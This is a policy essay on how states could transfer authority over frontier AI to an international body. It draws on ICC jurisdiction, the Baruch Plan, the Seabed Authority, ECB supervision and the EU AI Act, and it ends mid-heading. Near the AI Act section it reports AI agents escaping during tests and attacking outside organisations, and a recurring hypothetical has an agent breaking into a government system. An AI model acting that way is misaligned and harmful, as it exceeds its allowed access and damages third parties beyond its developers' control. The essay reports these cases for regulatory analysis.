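The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when no state with jurisdiction is dealing with the case properly. Apart from cases that the UN Security Council refers, it can generally try a case only if the accused is a national of a state that accepts its jurisdiction or the crime took place on such a state's territory. An American accused of a war crime in Afghanistan, which is a member of the court, could therefore face trial in The Hague even though the United States never joined.

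American negotiators argued in 1998 that the International Criminal Court's power to try citizens of non-member states broke the law of treaties, since a treaty can't bind a state that hasn't consented to it. Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the negotiations, replied that the treaty put no duties on non-members and only confirmed that people are subject to the laws of the places they travel to. David Scheffer, who had made the argument for the US government, wrote in 2020 that it had very little credibility left. The United States had itself supported tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone, which tried people whose home states hadn't consented.

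Other critics rely on a delegation theory, which holds that the court has only the powers its members gave it, and on the old legal principle that nobody can give what they do not have. Afghanistan had agreed that only the United States would try American troops there, and under the Oslo Accords the Palestinians had no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis. The law professor Michael Newton concludes that neither could give the ICC jurisdiction over those people. Germany made a similar argument to the court about Palestine in 2020.

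The ICC's judges have rejected the argument that a member's agreements with other governments limit the court's jurisdiction. They did so in 2019 for Afghanistan's agreement with the United States, and a majority did so in 2021 for the Oslo Accords. The prosecutor explained that such agreements may affect whether a member can hand over a suspect, but not whether the court may hear the case.

The law professor Leila Sadat (2023), in *The Conferred Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court*, rejects the delegation theory altogether. In her account of "collective conferral", states create international courts to do things that their national courts can't. No national court can normally settle a dispute between two sovereign states, for example, but the International Court of Justice can. On this view, an international court's jurisdiction depends on whether international law permits it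 to act and whether its founding treaty covers the case.

Sadat also argues that the delegation theory leads to absurd results. When she wrote, Ukraine had no law on crimes against humanity, so under the theory it would have had no jurisdiction to delegate if Russian soldiers committed them there. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the Nazi leaders, would also have lacked jurisdiction over these crimes, because no state had such a law in 1945.

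Her account explains the court's rulings on jurisdiction well, but the judges' own language is less clear-cut. The Nuremberg judges wrote that the Allies had done "together what any one of them might have done singly", which sounds much like pooling existing powers. In a 2019 decision on Myanmar, the ICC's judges said that members had transferred to the court the territorial jurisdiction they held under international law. Sadat calls that reasoning "slightly confused". The reasoning may also be a sign that neither theory is settled.

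### The US sanctions on the court

In 2020, the Trump administration sanctioned the ICC's chief prosecutor and one of her senior colleagues over the court's Afghanistan investigation. President Biden lifted the sanctions but maintained the US objection to the court trying Americans. Trump imposed sanctions again in 2025, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders.

On October 9, 2026, the US administration extended its sanctions from more than a dozen judges and prosecutors to the International Criminal Court itself. The sanctions block the court's assets under US jurisdiction and generally bar American companies and individuals from doing business with it (CBS News, *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court, vowing to dismantle it "brick by brick"*). The Treasury allowed some services to continue for 180 days while the court's members tried to meet American demands.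 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Americans were not subject to the court's jurisdiction (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, 2026).

Eight governments, including those of Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, objected to the US sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) in a joint statement. The Netherlands, which hosts the court, discussed using the EU's "blocking statute", which could stop European companies from complying with the sanctions. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) warns that banks outside the United States may still drop the court to protect their own access to American banking. Human Rights Watch is a campaign group suing to overturn the sanctions, but its warning is plausible.

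Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026) reports that the court had already moved its office computers from Microsoft software to open-source alternatives. An AI authority would have much more trouble replacing its American suppliers, because it would need large amounts of computing power, mostly from American chips, and access to models that American companies control. A legal victory over a non-party would be of little use if that state could switch off the authority's test equipment.

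### How far the argument carries to companies

Sadat's theory would not help an AI authority much. She limits it to crimes under international law, and training a model carelessly isn't one.

The delegation theory, which Sadat rejects, is more useful here. Under it, an international authority can do only what its members could do themselves. That still allows quite a lot, because states routinely regulate foreign companies that sell in their markets or cause harm on their territory. EU members, for example, gave the European Commission the power to fine developers, including American ones, although the United States never agreed to this. Sadat counts the EU among the few bodies to which states have really transferred sovereign powers.

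The territorial link is a little harder to establish for software. Kirsch's reply about travellers covers American soldiers who went to Afghanistan, but not OpenAI's engineers, who didn't go to Australia. The ICC's decision on Myanmar is a closer precedent. More than 750,000 Rohingya had fled attacks in Myanmar, a non-member, into Bangladesh, a member. The judges held that they had jurisdiction if at least part of a crime took place on a member's territory, and deportation includes crossing the border. Similarly, part of an AI agent's break-in takes place where the server is, wherever the agent's developer is based.

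Suppose A stays out of the AI treaty. If only C joins, the authority could investigate the break-in, fine the developer's local subsidiary and close C's market to its models. If B joins too, the authority could also inspect the data centre during training, but it still couldn't demand anything at the headquarters in A. If the developer also trained its models in A, the authority would have no firm legal basis for regulating them until they entered a member's market or caused damage in a member state.

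A non-party could shrink even this power through private deals. The Bush administration made more than 100 agreements in which ICC members promised not to hand Americans over to the court. A government outside the AI treaty could likewise offer a country chips in return for a promise to leave that government's AI companies to its own regulator. If the delegation theory is right, a country that made this promise before joining the treaty would have no power over those companies to transfer. The treaty should therefore forbid such promises and require new members to end any they have already made.

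### Constitutional limits

Under international law, an organisation's powers can grow without a new treaty. The UN Charter requires the permanent members' "concurring votes" for important Security Council decisions, but the Council has long treated these decisions as valid even when a permanent member abstains. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971 because UN members had generally accepted it. Sarooshi argues that even one decision can change an organisation's rules if the members knew of the decision and could have objected but didn't. He concedes that small states may struggle to keep track of everything an organisation decides.

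National constitutions set stricter limits on transferring authority. The leading American case concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, agreed to end its use in developed countries by 2005, except for critical uses that they would approve at later meetings. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), claiming that the agency's rules allowed more methyl bromide than those later decisions permitted.

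In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce the later decisions as law. The judges wrote that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about handing lawmaking to an international body. They read the treaty and the Clean Air Act in a way that avoided those questions, so they did not decide whether such a transfer is unconstitutional.

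An AI authority would constantly make decisions such as lowering a compute threshold or refusing a licence. After *NRDC v. EPA*, an American developer could argue that these decisions didn't bind it until Congress, or an agency acting under a statute, adopted them. Congress can adopt some decisions in advance. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments" that its members adopt later, such as faster cuts in chemicals already on the list. A statute on AI could similarly direct the Commerce Department to issue a matching order whenever the authority made certain decisions, perhaps after a short period for objections. This would be slower than a direct order from the authority, but easier to defend in court.

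Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes such transfers easier. Article 24 allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by ordinary law. Article 23, which deals with the EU, also requires the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. Transfers to the EU that alter the substance of the constitution need two-thirds majorities in both chambers. No majority can give up the constitution's core principles, such as human dignity and democracy.

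A transfer of authority can be struck down if parliament approves it under the wrong voting rule. In 2017 the Bundestag, the main chamber of Germany's parliament, unanimously approved a treaty for a European patent court with only about 35 members present. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the approval in 2020 because the treaty was so closely tied to the EU that it needed the votes of two-thirds of all members. An AI treaty that relied heavily on the EU's AI Act could need the same two-thirds majority.

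### Withdrawal

A state that can leave a treaty can take its power back, so how much power it has given away depends partly on the treaty's exit clause. If a treaty has no such clause, a state can usually withdraw only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

Treaties differ in how much notice a state must give before leaving. A state can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. ICC members must give a year's notice, and leaving doesn't cancel obligations that arose while they were members. Burundi left in October 2017 after the prosecutor began examining alleged crimes there. Two days before its withdrawal took effect, the judges authorised a full investigation, and the court kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed while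 Burundi was a member.

Three months' notice of withdrawal would be too short for AI. A large training run can last longer than that, so a government could give notice when its leading developer started one and leave the treaty before the model was ready for testing. A year would be safer, with a rule that the authority keeps its powers over any model whose training began before the state left. A departing government could still refuse to let inspectors in, and nobody could force it to comply.

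### A framework convention with later protocols

States that are wary of transferring a lot of authority at once could do it in stages. They could start with a framework convention, which sets out general duties and institutions, and add the details in later agreements called protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas say this may be the most workable treaty design for AI. But they warn that many framework conventions have achieved little, and recommend a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations on matters where states already agree.

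The ozone treaties are an encouraging precedent for following a general agreement with binding obligations. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mostly committed states to research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts in ozone-depleting substances two years later. The climate treaties are a warning, because the United States ratified the 1992 framework convention but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for rich countries.

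For AI, the convention itself could require incident reports from developers, since a state gives up little by passing them on. One protocol could then add inspections, and another the power to delay a release. Each would need separate ratification, so legislators would know what powers they were handing over. The danger is that A might accept the reporting requirement but refuse both protocols, leaving B and C with an authority that received information but had little power to act on it.

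An AI treaty should require a new protocol to give the authority new powers, but not to change technical figures. The Montreal Protocol's members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the change then binds every member without another ratification. An AI treaty could let its members change compute thresholds in the same way, within a range that legislators approved when they ratified the treaty.

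## Exclusive authority: one body alone decides

A state transfers the most power when it can no longer act for itself, as would happen if only an international authority could license frontier models.

### What exclusivity requires

The treaty would have to define the authority's exclusive field clearly enough for officials to tell what falls within it. "Permission to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP" would be clear enough, but "AI safety" would be too vague, because a government couldn't tell whether its law on chatbots for children had become invalid.

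The treaty would also have to ban parallel national decisions, including stricter ones. A state couldn't approve a model that the authority had refused. If the authority's exclusive field covered release as well as training, the state would also have to admit a model that the authority had approved, even if the state's own experts thought it dangerous.

If the authority lacked staff, nobody could decide, because national regulators would no longer have the power to. Before the ban took effect, the authority would need engineers who can test a model and inspectors who can read a data centre's records.

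Finally, someone has to decide whether a borderline case falls within the authority's exclusive field. If each state decides for itself, it can keep any case it likes, but if the authority decides, its field may keep growing. A court could eventually settle the dispute, though the treaty would have to specify who acts in the meantime.

Suppose A, B and C have all joined an authority with exclusive power over the training and release of frontier models. The developer in A applies to the authority for a licence, and the authority inspects the data centre in B. After the agent breaks into C's government system, only the authority can order the developer to repair or withdraw the model. C's police can still investigate the break-in as a crime, because criminal law is outside the authority's field, and C must be free to disconnect its own servers at once. But if the authority also had exclusive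 power over incident reporting, a national regulator like the one Australia announced in November couldn't penalise a frontier developer for reporting late.

Exclusive authority could cause the worst disputes over borderline cases. When the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used export controls to respond to a flaw in one model's safeguards. An international authority would probably have called that a decision about model safety, while the United States would have called it a matter of national security.

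Four earlier attempts at exclusive power ran into different versions of these problems.

| Body | What it alone would decide | What states kept | Where it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (proposed 1946) | Who does dangerous atomic work, and who gets a licence for the rest | Peaceful work, under licence | The Soviet Union never agreed |
| International Seabed Authority | Who may mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction | Sponsoring and supervising mining companies | The United States never joined and is processing its own permits |
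| European Central Bank | Licences for all banks in the system, and daily supervision of the large ones | Daily supervision of small banks, consumer protection, and money laundering rules | A bank collapsed over money laundering, which the ECB didn't police |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Whether developers of general-purpose models have met their duties | Oversight of most other AI systems | The Act may not cover agents that escape during tests |

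### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a committee advising the US government, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, did the most to shape the report. The authority would have been the sole owner of atomic technology, according to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*. States could have done safer work, such as making isotopes for hospitals, only with a licence from the authority.

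The committee considered leaving atomic plants in national hands and sending inspectors, but expected this to fail because the inspectors would constantly have to judge what a plant's owners intended. If only the authority may run such plants, finding any other one is enough to establish a violation. This is still the best argument for exclusive control of a dangerous technology, but it works less well for AI because a large data centre, unlike a uranium enrichment plant, has many innocent uses.

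The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. He had added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates privately called this clause "unrealistic".

The order of the steps was just as contentious. Under Baruch's terms, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working, according to a telegram from Australia's foreign minister (*312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to the US ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). Baruch's order would have opened Soviet mines and plants to foreigners while the Americans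 still had their bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

A majority of the UN commission supported the American approach. Its first report said no government could veto the control agency's work, but the commission never specified how the agency would relate to the Security Council, according to a 1949 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. The Soviet Union later accepted that the ban and the controls could begin together, but it still vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested its own bomb the next year.

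A better veto clause might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Talks on an exclusive AI authority could stall over the same question of timing, because the country with the best models would want the controls to work before it gave up its lead, while its main rival would want it to stop first.

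### The International Seabed Authority

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, created the International Seabed Authority, which has exclusive power over mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. This seabed makes up about 54% of the world's ocean area, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). To mine there, a company needs a contract with the authority and the sponsorship of a member state, which must supervise the company. Members may not recognise mining rights acquired any other way.

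The authority has issued exploration contracts, but it still had no rules for commercial mining in January 2026. Under a supplementary agreement, if a member asks for the rules on behalf of a company that wants to mine, the authority has two years to finish them. After that, it must consider the company's application even if the rules are unfinished. Nauru, a Pacific island state, made such a request in 2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed in July 2023 without any rules, and members disagreed about what "consider" obliged them to do.

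The company then turned to the United States, which never joined the convention. A 1980 law lets the US government license its own citizens and companies to mine in international waters. The law claims no sovereignty over the seabed and relies only on nationality, so the Canadian firm applied through an American subsidiary. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up such permits. S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026) reported that a January 2026 rule merged the separate reviews for exploration and mining into one.

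The company also expanded its application from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres of seabed, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. Two conservation groups sued in September over the US agency's certification of the exploration application, because the agency hadn't let the public see the studies behind it. On November 9 the company said it expected a decision on its permits by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

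Exclusive power has still made the American route riskier. Experts told S&P Global that companies with US permits could face expensive litigation. Member countries' duty not to recognise mining rights claimed outside the treaty might also discourage buyers there. An AI treaty could similarly require members to keep unlicensed models off their markets. This would put more pressure on AI developers than on miners, because AI companies want customers everywhere, while a miner can sell all its nickel in one country.

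The seabed authority's slowness caused much of the damage. The United States had been outside the convention for decades, but the company worked within the system until the promised rules failed to appear. An AI authority that took years to write its licensing rules would give developers a similar excuse much sooner.

### The European Central Bank's supervision of banks

Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised banks in the euro area, after a crisis in which national supervisors had often been lenient with their own banks. The existing EU treaty let governments give the ECB "specific tasks" in bank supervision by unanimous vote, so they didn't need a new one.

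The ECB grants and withdraws the licence of every bank in the system but supervises only "significant" ones from day to day. A bank is significant if it has more than €30 billion in assets or meets another criterion, such as being among the three most important banks in its country. The ECB directly supervises a little over 100 banking groups, which hold more than four-fifths of the system's assets. National authorities supervise the remaining banks under the ECB's guidance, and the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them.

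Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a development bank owned by a German state, challenged being classed as significant. It had more than €30 billion in assets but did low-risk work, and it argued that German supervisors could oversee it well enough. The rules allow an exception if "particular circumstances" make it inappropriate to class a large bank as significant. In 2017 the EU's General Court ruled that the bank would have to show that national supervision would achieve the law's aims better, not merely as well. The Court of Justice dismissed the bank's appeal in 2019.

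The EU courts also treated the ECB's competence as exclusive, with national authorities only helping to carry it out for small banks. Two months later, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the system partly because it read the same law as letting national supervisors still act under powers of their own. The disagreement has had little practical effect so far because both readings let the system stand, but it shows that states can share an exclusive system for years without agreeing on which powers they gave up.

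The ECB's authority also did not cover money laundering, which was policed nationally. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, a large Latvian bank, of money laundering and proposed to cut it off from the American financial system. Customers withdrew their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The ECB could close the bank but could not investigate the allegations that had brought it down. An AI authority with exclusive power over model safety could have the same problem if a national agency controlled cybersecurity.

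The €30 billion test is still a useful model for AI despite the money laundering gap. A compute threshold could likewise determine which models the authority supervises, with a narrow exception for developers who can show that a national regulator would do better. The authority could also have the right to take over supervision of smaller models that prove dangerous. It could follow the ECB's approach to staffing too. ECB officials lead joint teams that include supervisors from the national authorities, so the ECB didn't have to replace everyone who already knew the banks.

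### The European Commission and general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act contains the nearest working example of exclusive power over AI developers. Article 88 gives the European Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office. According to Recital 162, the aim was to make the best use of expertise at EU level. The Act rests mainly on the EU's existing treaty power to harmonise rules for its internal market, so national parliaments didn't have to ratify a new treaty.

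National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, and the dividing line is between a model and the products that companies build on it. The AI Office also oversees systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office would therefore oversee a developer's own chatbot, while a national authority would normally oversee a hospital's triage software if another company built it on the same model.

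The Commission couldn't enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that it can now demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's access to the market. Article 101 lets it fine developers that intentionally or negligently break their duties, ignore its requests, or refuse it access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. More detailed rules on testing models and on proceedings that may end in a fine took effect on August 10.

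The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other set, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

Escaped AI agents were a harder test for the Commission. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked both companies about such incidents in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, and sent more questions on November 6. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents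 as the Act requires. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported her saying that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information about the incidents and was assessing the answers. It hadn't fined or opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected proceedings in December or January.

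The Commission's power may not even reach these cases, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety group Apollo Research, analyses the related problem of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. It finds several readings of the law that would cover them, but also objections based on the research exemption. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but a developer whose agent escapes can reply that it never planned such a test.

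If the exemption does apply, exclusivity could widen the gap. A national regulator would have no power to enforce the Act's duties for these models, although it could still use other laws, such as those on cybersecurity. A treaty should therefore let states act wherever the authority's own rules don't apply.

In a recent open letter, several civil society groups and researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check compute use and test results for itself, and to escalate from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The criticism is fair, but four months is too short to call the Commission's approach a failure, since its competition cases against large technology companies have often taken years.

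Even if the Commission succeeds, an international authority would find its approach difficult to copy. The EU already had courts, a common budget and a rich market that developers don't want to lose. The Commission's authority is also exclusive only within the EU. No member state can overrule it on a model's compliance with these duties, but the US federal government and California can make their own decisions about the same model.

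### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, a much more drastic step than creating a single regulator. It would first try to make provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and only then slowly build more capable ones. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific breakthroughs such as new medicines. Companies could still build narrow systems, for instance to detect fraud or read medical images.

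Member states would enforce the monopoly by ordering cloud providers to refuse any training run above a threshold, set at 10²⁴ FLOP in the proposal, and by verifying each other's compliance. They would also keep advanced chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules. A less strict variant in the proposal has two thresholds, where runs above the lower one would face national oversight and only runs above the higher one would be illegal.

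The consortium would thus have the exclusive right to build, while states would keep the power to compel compliance. In the three-state case, A would have to stop its own company from training frontier models, and the cloud provider in B would have to refuse the job. C would gain most, because the break-in would never happen if the ban held. But if an agent escaped from the consortium, C would have to complain to the organisation that had built the agent. The proposal gives the consortium no separate regulator, although it says an international auditor could complement the consortium.

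The threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. The earlier example model would exceed it by a factor of twelve, so its developer would have to split the run equally among thirteen sites to keep each below it.

The proposal acknowledges that better training methods would weaken the link between compute and ability, and recommends that members lower the threshold over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, the threshold would have to fall to 10²³ FLOP after about three years and four months, and to 10²² FLOP after less than seven years. The ban would then cover many more universities and small companies, and it would be harder to enforce because training above the threshold would require fewer chips.

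Hausenloy and colleagues admit other weaknesses. A single secretive laboratory could slow safety research, which benefits from different approaches, so they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs as an alternative. Admitting every country's scientists would make leaks more likely, so they propose opening the ban to all states but limiting the most sensitive research to a few people. States shut out of that research might question the value of joining, though they would still get economic benefits and, if the plan worked, a safer world.

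They deliberately do not address whether governments would agree. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home and then turn the bans into a treaty. That would have been difficult in 2023, and it would be harder now that hundreds of millions of people use models above the threshold.

### The case for exclusivity, and the objections to it

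Exclusivity prevents developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. If several states could each license a model, developers would apply to the easiest one, and the others would feel pressure to relax their rules. An exclusive authority could also see all of a training run that a company had split among several countries, and it could not ignore a warning on the assumption that another regulator was dealing with it.

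These benefits exist only among members, however. The Metals Company found a more willing regulator by going outside the system. Exclusivity may even increase the number of outsiders, because states would have to give up more than under a shared system. Supporters can reply that members could close their markets to unlicensed models and refuse to sell chips to non-members. That would be a serious threat to a small country hoping to become a haven for developers, but much less of one to the United States, which designs most of the chips.

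The objection from concentrated power applies most strongly to MAGIC. Whoever controlled the world's only advanced AI laboratory might gain an enormous economic and military advantage, and the country that hosted it could seize it. The planners of 1946 had a similar worry about atomic plants and suggested spreading them among several nations, so that no country could gain too much by seizing those on its soil. A network of laboratories in different countries could do the same for AI. An authority that only licensed models would be less tempting to seize, but it could still favour the companies of its most powerful members. Fixed terms for its leaders, public reasons for its decisions and review by a court would help, but they would do little if one state supplied most of the money and computers.

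A single decision-maker also means that one mistake applies everywhere. West Germany allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957, and dozens of other countries followed. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Americans largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. If one world regulator had approved the drug, she would have had no power to refuse it.

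The usual reply is that a bad drug mostly harms people in the country that approved it, whereas an agent from a badly tested model can break into computers anywhere. Kelsey could protect Americans from West Germany's mistake, but a careful regulator in C can't protect people there if A lets a dangerous developer carry on. This is a good reason to stop states from being more lenient than the authority, but it doesn't explain why they shouldn't be stricter.

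States also learn from each other's experiments. The EU, California and New York have chosen different thresholds and reporting duties, and in a few years other governments may be able to see which ones worked. Some of that competition is harmless, such as trying out different forms for incident reports, but competition over whether to release a dangerous model is not, because people outside the experiment would bear much of the risk.

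As a compromise, the authority could have the exclusive power to approve frontier models, while any member could refuse an approved model at home. No state could then become a haven for careless developers, and a reviewer like Kelsey could still refuse a model. Developers would dislike having a model allowed in some countries and refused in others, and governments might use refusals to protect their own companies from foreign competition. Requiring governments to base refusals on published safety evidence would limit that abuse, though a determined government could probably find some evidence to justify a refusal.

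## Concurrent authority: states and the international body share the power

States already share a little power with the authority if they can refuse a model it has approved. Under fully concurrent authority, a state and the international body could each investigate a developer, give it orders and fine it. The treaty would therefore need an allocation rule to settle disputes between them.

In the three-state case, A's regulator might tell the developer to delete the agent while the authority tells the developer to keep it as evidence. Or each might do nothing, assuming the other was handling the case.

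International courts and the EU have used three rules for dividing authority: complementarity, primacy and takeover on notice. Researchers have proposed a fourth for AI, which gives each body a different task.

| Rule | When the international body may act | Time limits | Who settles a dispute | Work already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity (International Criminal Court) | When no competent state is genuinely acting | One month for a state to claim a case; review after six months | The court's own judges | The prosecutor's earlier steps stay valid |
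| Primacy (Yugoslavia tribunal) | At any stage of a national case | 60 days for the state to comply | The tribunal's own judges | The state hands over its file |
| Takeover on notice (EU competition law) | When the Commission opens formal proceedings | 30 days' warning of a national order; usually two months to allocate a case | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | Authorities can share their evidence |
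| Division by task (proposed for AI) | At any time, within its own task | None proposed | No rule proposed | One body's findings support the other's orders |

### Complementarity

Under complementarity, an international body acts only when the state with jurisdiction is unwilling or unable to act properly. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, sets out how this works.

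Before opening most investigations, the ICC prosecutor has to notify every member and any other state that would normally have jurisdiction. The notice can be confidential, and the prosecutor can leave out details that might lead someone to destroy evidence. A state then has a month to say that it is investigating the crimes itself, or already has. If it asks the prosecutor to defer to its investigation, the prosecutor must do so unless the court's judges authorise the prosecutor to go ahead. The prosecutor can review the deferral after six months, or sooner if the state's willingness or ability to investigate changes significantly.

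The judges look for three signs of unwillingness: proceedings meant to shield the suspect, unjustified delay, and a lack of independence or impartiality. A state is unable if its judicial system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that it can't obtain the suspect or the evidence, or otherwise can't carry out its proceedings. These tests apply only if a state has investigated, because otherwise the court has no investigation to defer to.

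A state can also challenge a particular case later, normally only once. The prosecutor must then suspend the investigation until the judges rule, but earlier steps and warrants stay valid. With the judges' permission, the prosecutor can still secure evidence that might otherwise disappear.

Complementarity leaves states with most of the work, and they give up little by accepting it. But arguments over who should act can take a long time. In November 2021, the Philippines asked the ICC to defer to Philippine inquiries into killings in the country's "war on drugs", and the judges didn't let the prosecutor resume investigating until January 2023.

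### Primacy

Primacy lets an international body take over a matter from a state that is already dealing with it. The UN Security Council gave this power to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which it created in 1993. National courts could still try war crimes from the conflict, but the tribunal could ask them to give up a case at any stage.

*The Yugoslav Tribunal and Deferral of National Prosecutions of War Criminals* (Beane, 1996) lists the grounds on which the tribunal could ask a national court to hand over a case. It could do so if the national court was treating a war crime as an ordinary crime, was biased, was shielding the accused, or was making too little effort. It could also ask for a case that was closely related to its own work, even if the national court had done nothing wrong.

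The prosecutor proposed each request and the tribunal's judges decided whether to make it. The state then had to send its findings and court records. If it hadn't taken adequate steps within 60 days, the judges could have the matter reported to the Security Council. The tribunal could retry someone after a national judgment, but only if the national court had treated the act as an ordinary crime or had held a biased or sham trial.

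Primacy still depended on national law. Germany was already prosecuting Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, when the tribunal asked for his case in November 1994. German officials were willing to hand it over but said they needed a new law first, which parliament passed on March 31, 1995. The handover took at least four months even though the government cooperated. An AI treaty with a primacy rule should require states to pass such laws before they join.

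In 1996, the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked Yugoslavia to give up its investigation of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier accused of taking part in the Srebrenica massacre. He argued that two investigations would burden traumatised witnesses and might produce inconsistent testimony. Similarly, two teams of evaluators might test slightly different versions of the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and the developer could then quote the conclusion it preferred.

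The tribunal later moved away from primacy and sought to send some cases back to national courts. *Referral of Indictments to National Courts* (2007) quotes the tribunal's prosecutor as arguing that one defendant's alleged crimes were serious but did not require an international trial. Schabas finds in *Principle 20. Jurisdiction International and Internationalized Criminal Tribunals* that national and international courts often cooperate in practice, although the rules suggest conflict.

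### Takeover in EU competition law

The European Commission and national authorities can all act against cartels and against companies that abuse a dominant position. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) requires a national authority to tell the Commission about a case before or just after its first formal investigative step. The authority must also give the Commission at least 30 days' notice before ordering a company to end an infringement.

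The Commission can take the case by opening formal proceedings. National authorities then lose their power to apply the EU rules to it. If a national authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it first.

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on cooperation within the Network of Competition Authorities* (2004) explains how the authorities divide cases among themselves, normally within two months. An authority is well placed to take a case if the conduct has a real link to its territory and the authority can end the whole infringement and gather the evidence. By this test, A could usually take the three-state case, but C couldn't, because it has no power over the developer's headquarters.

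After those two months, the Commission normally takes a case over only for one of these reasons:

- national authorities are about to reach conflicting decisions;
- a planned decision obviously contradicts settled case law;
- a national authority is dragging out the case;
- the EU needs a Commission decision to develop its policy or enforce the rules effectively;
- the national authority doesn't object.

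If a national authority is already acting on a case, the Commission has to give its reasons in writing for taking it over. National authorities can ask for a meeting of their advisory committee beforehand, but they can't veto the takeover. The Commission and the national authorities can share evidence, including business secrets, so the Commission doesn't have to start again.

National authorities made more than 90% of the decisions applying these rules between 2004 and 2021, according to the European Commission's *ECN+ Directive* page. This suggests that a central body can hold the power to take over cases while national authorities decide most of them. But an AI treaty shouldn't copy the system's test for allocating cases. Under the notice, the Commission is "particularly well placed" to act when conduct affects more than three member states. Frontier models are sold almost everywhere,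 so the same test would send nearly every case to the international authority.

### Division by task: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

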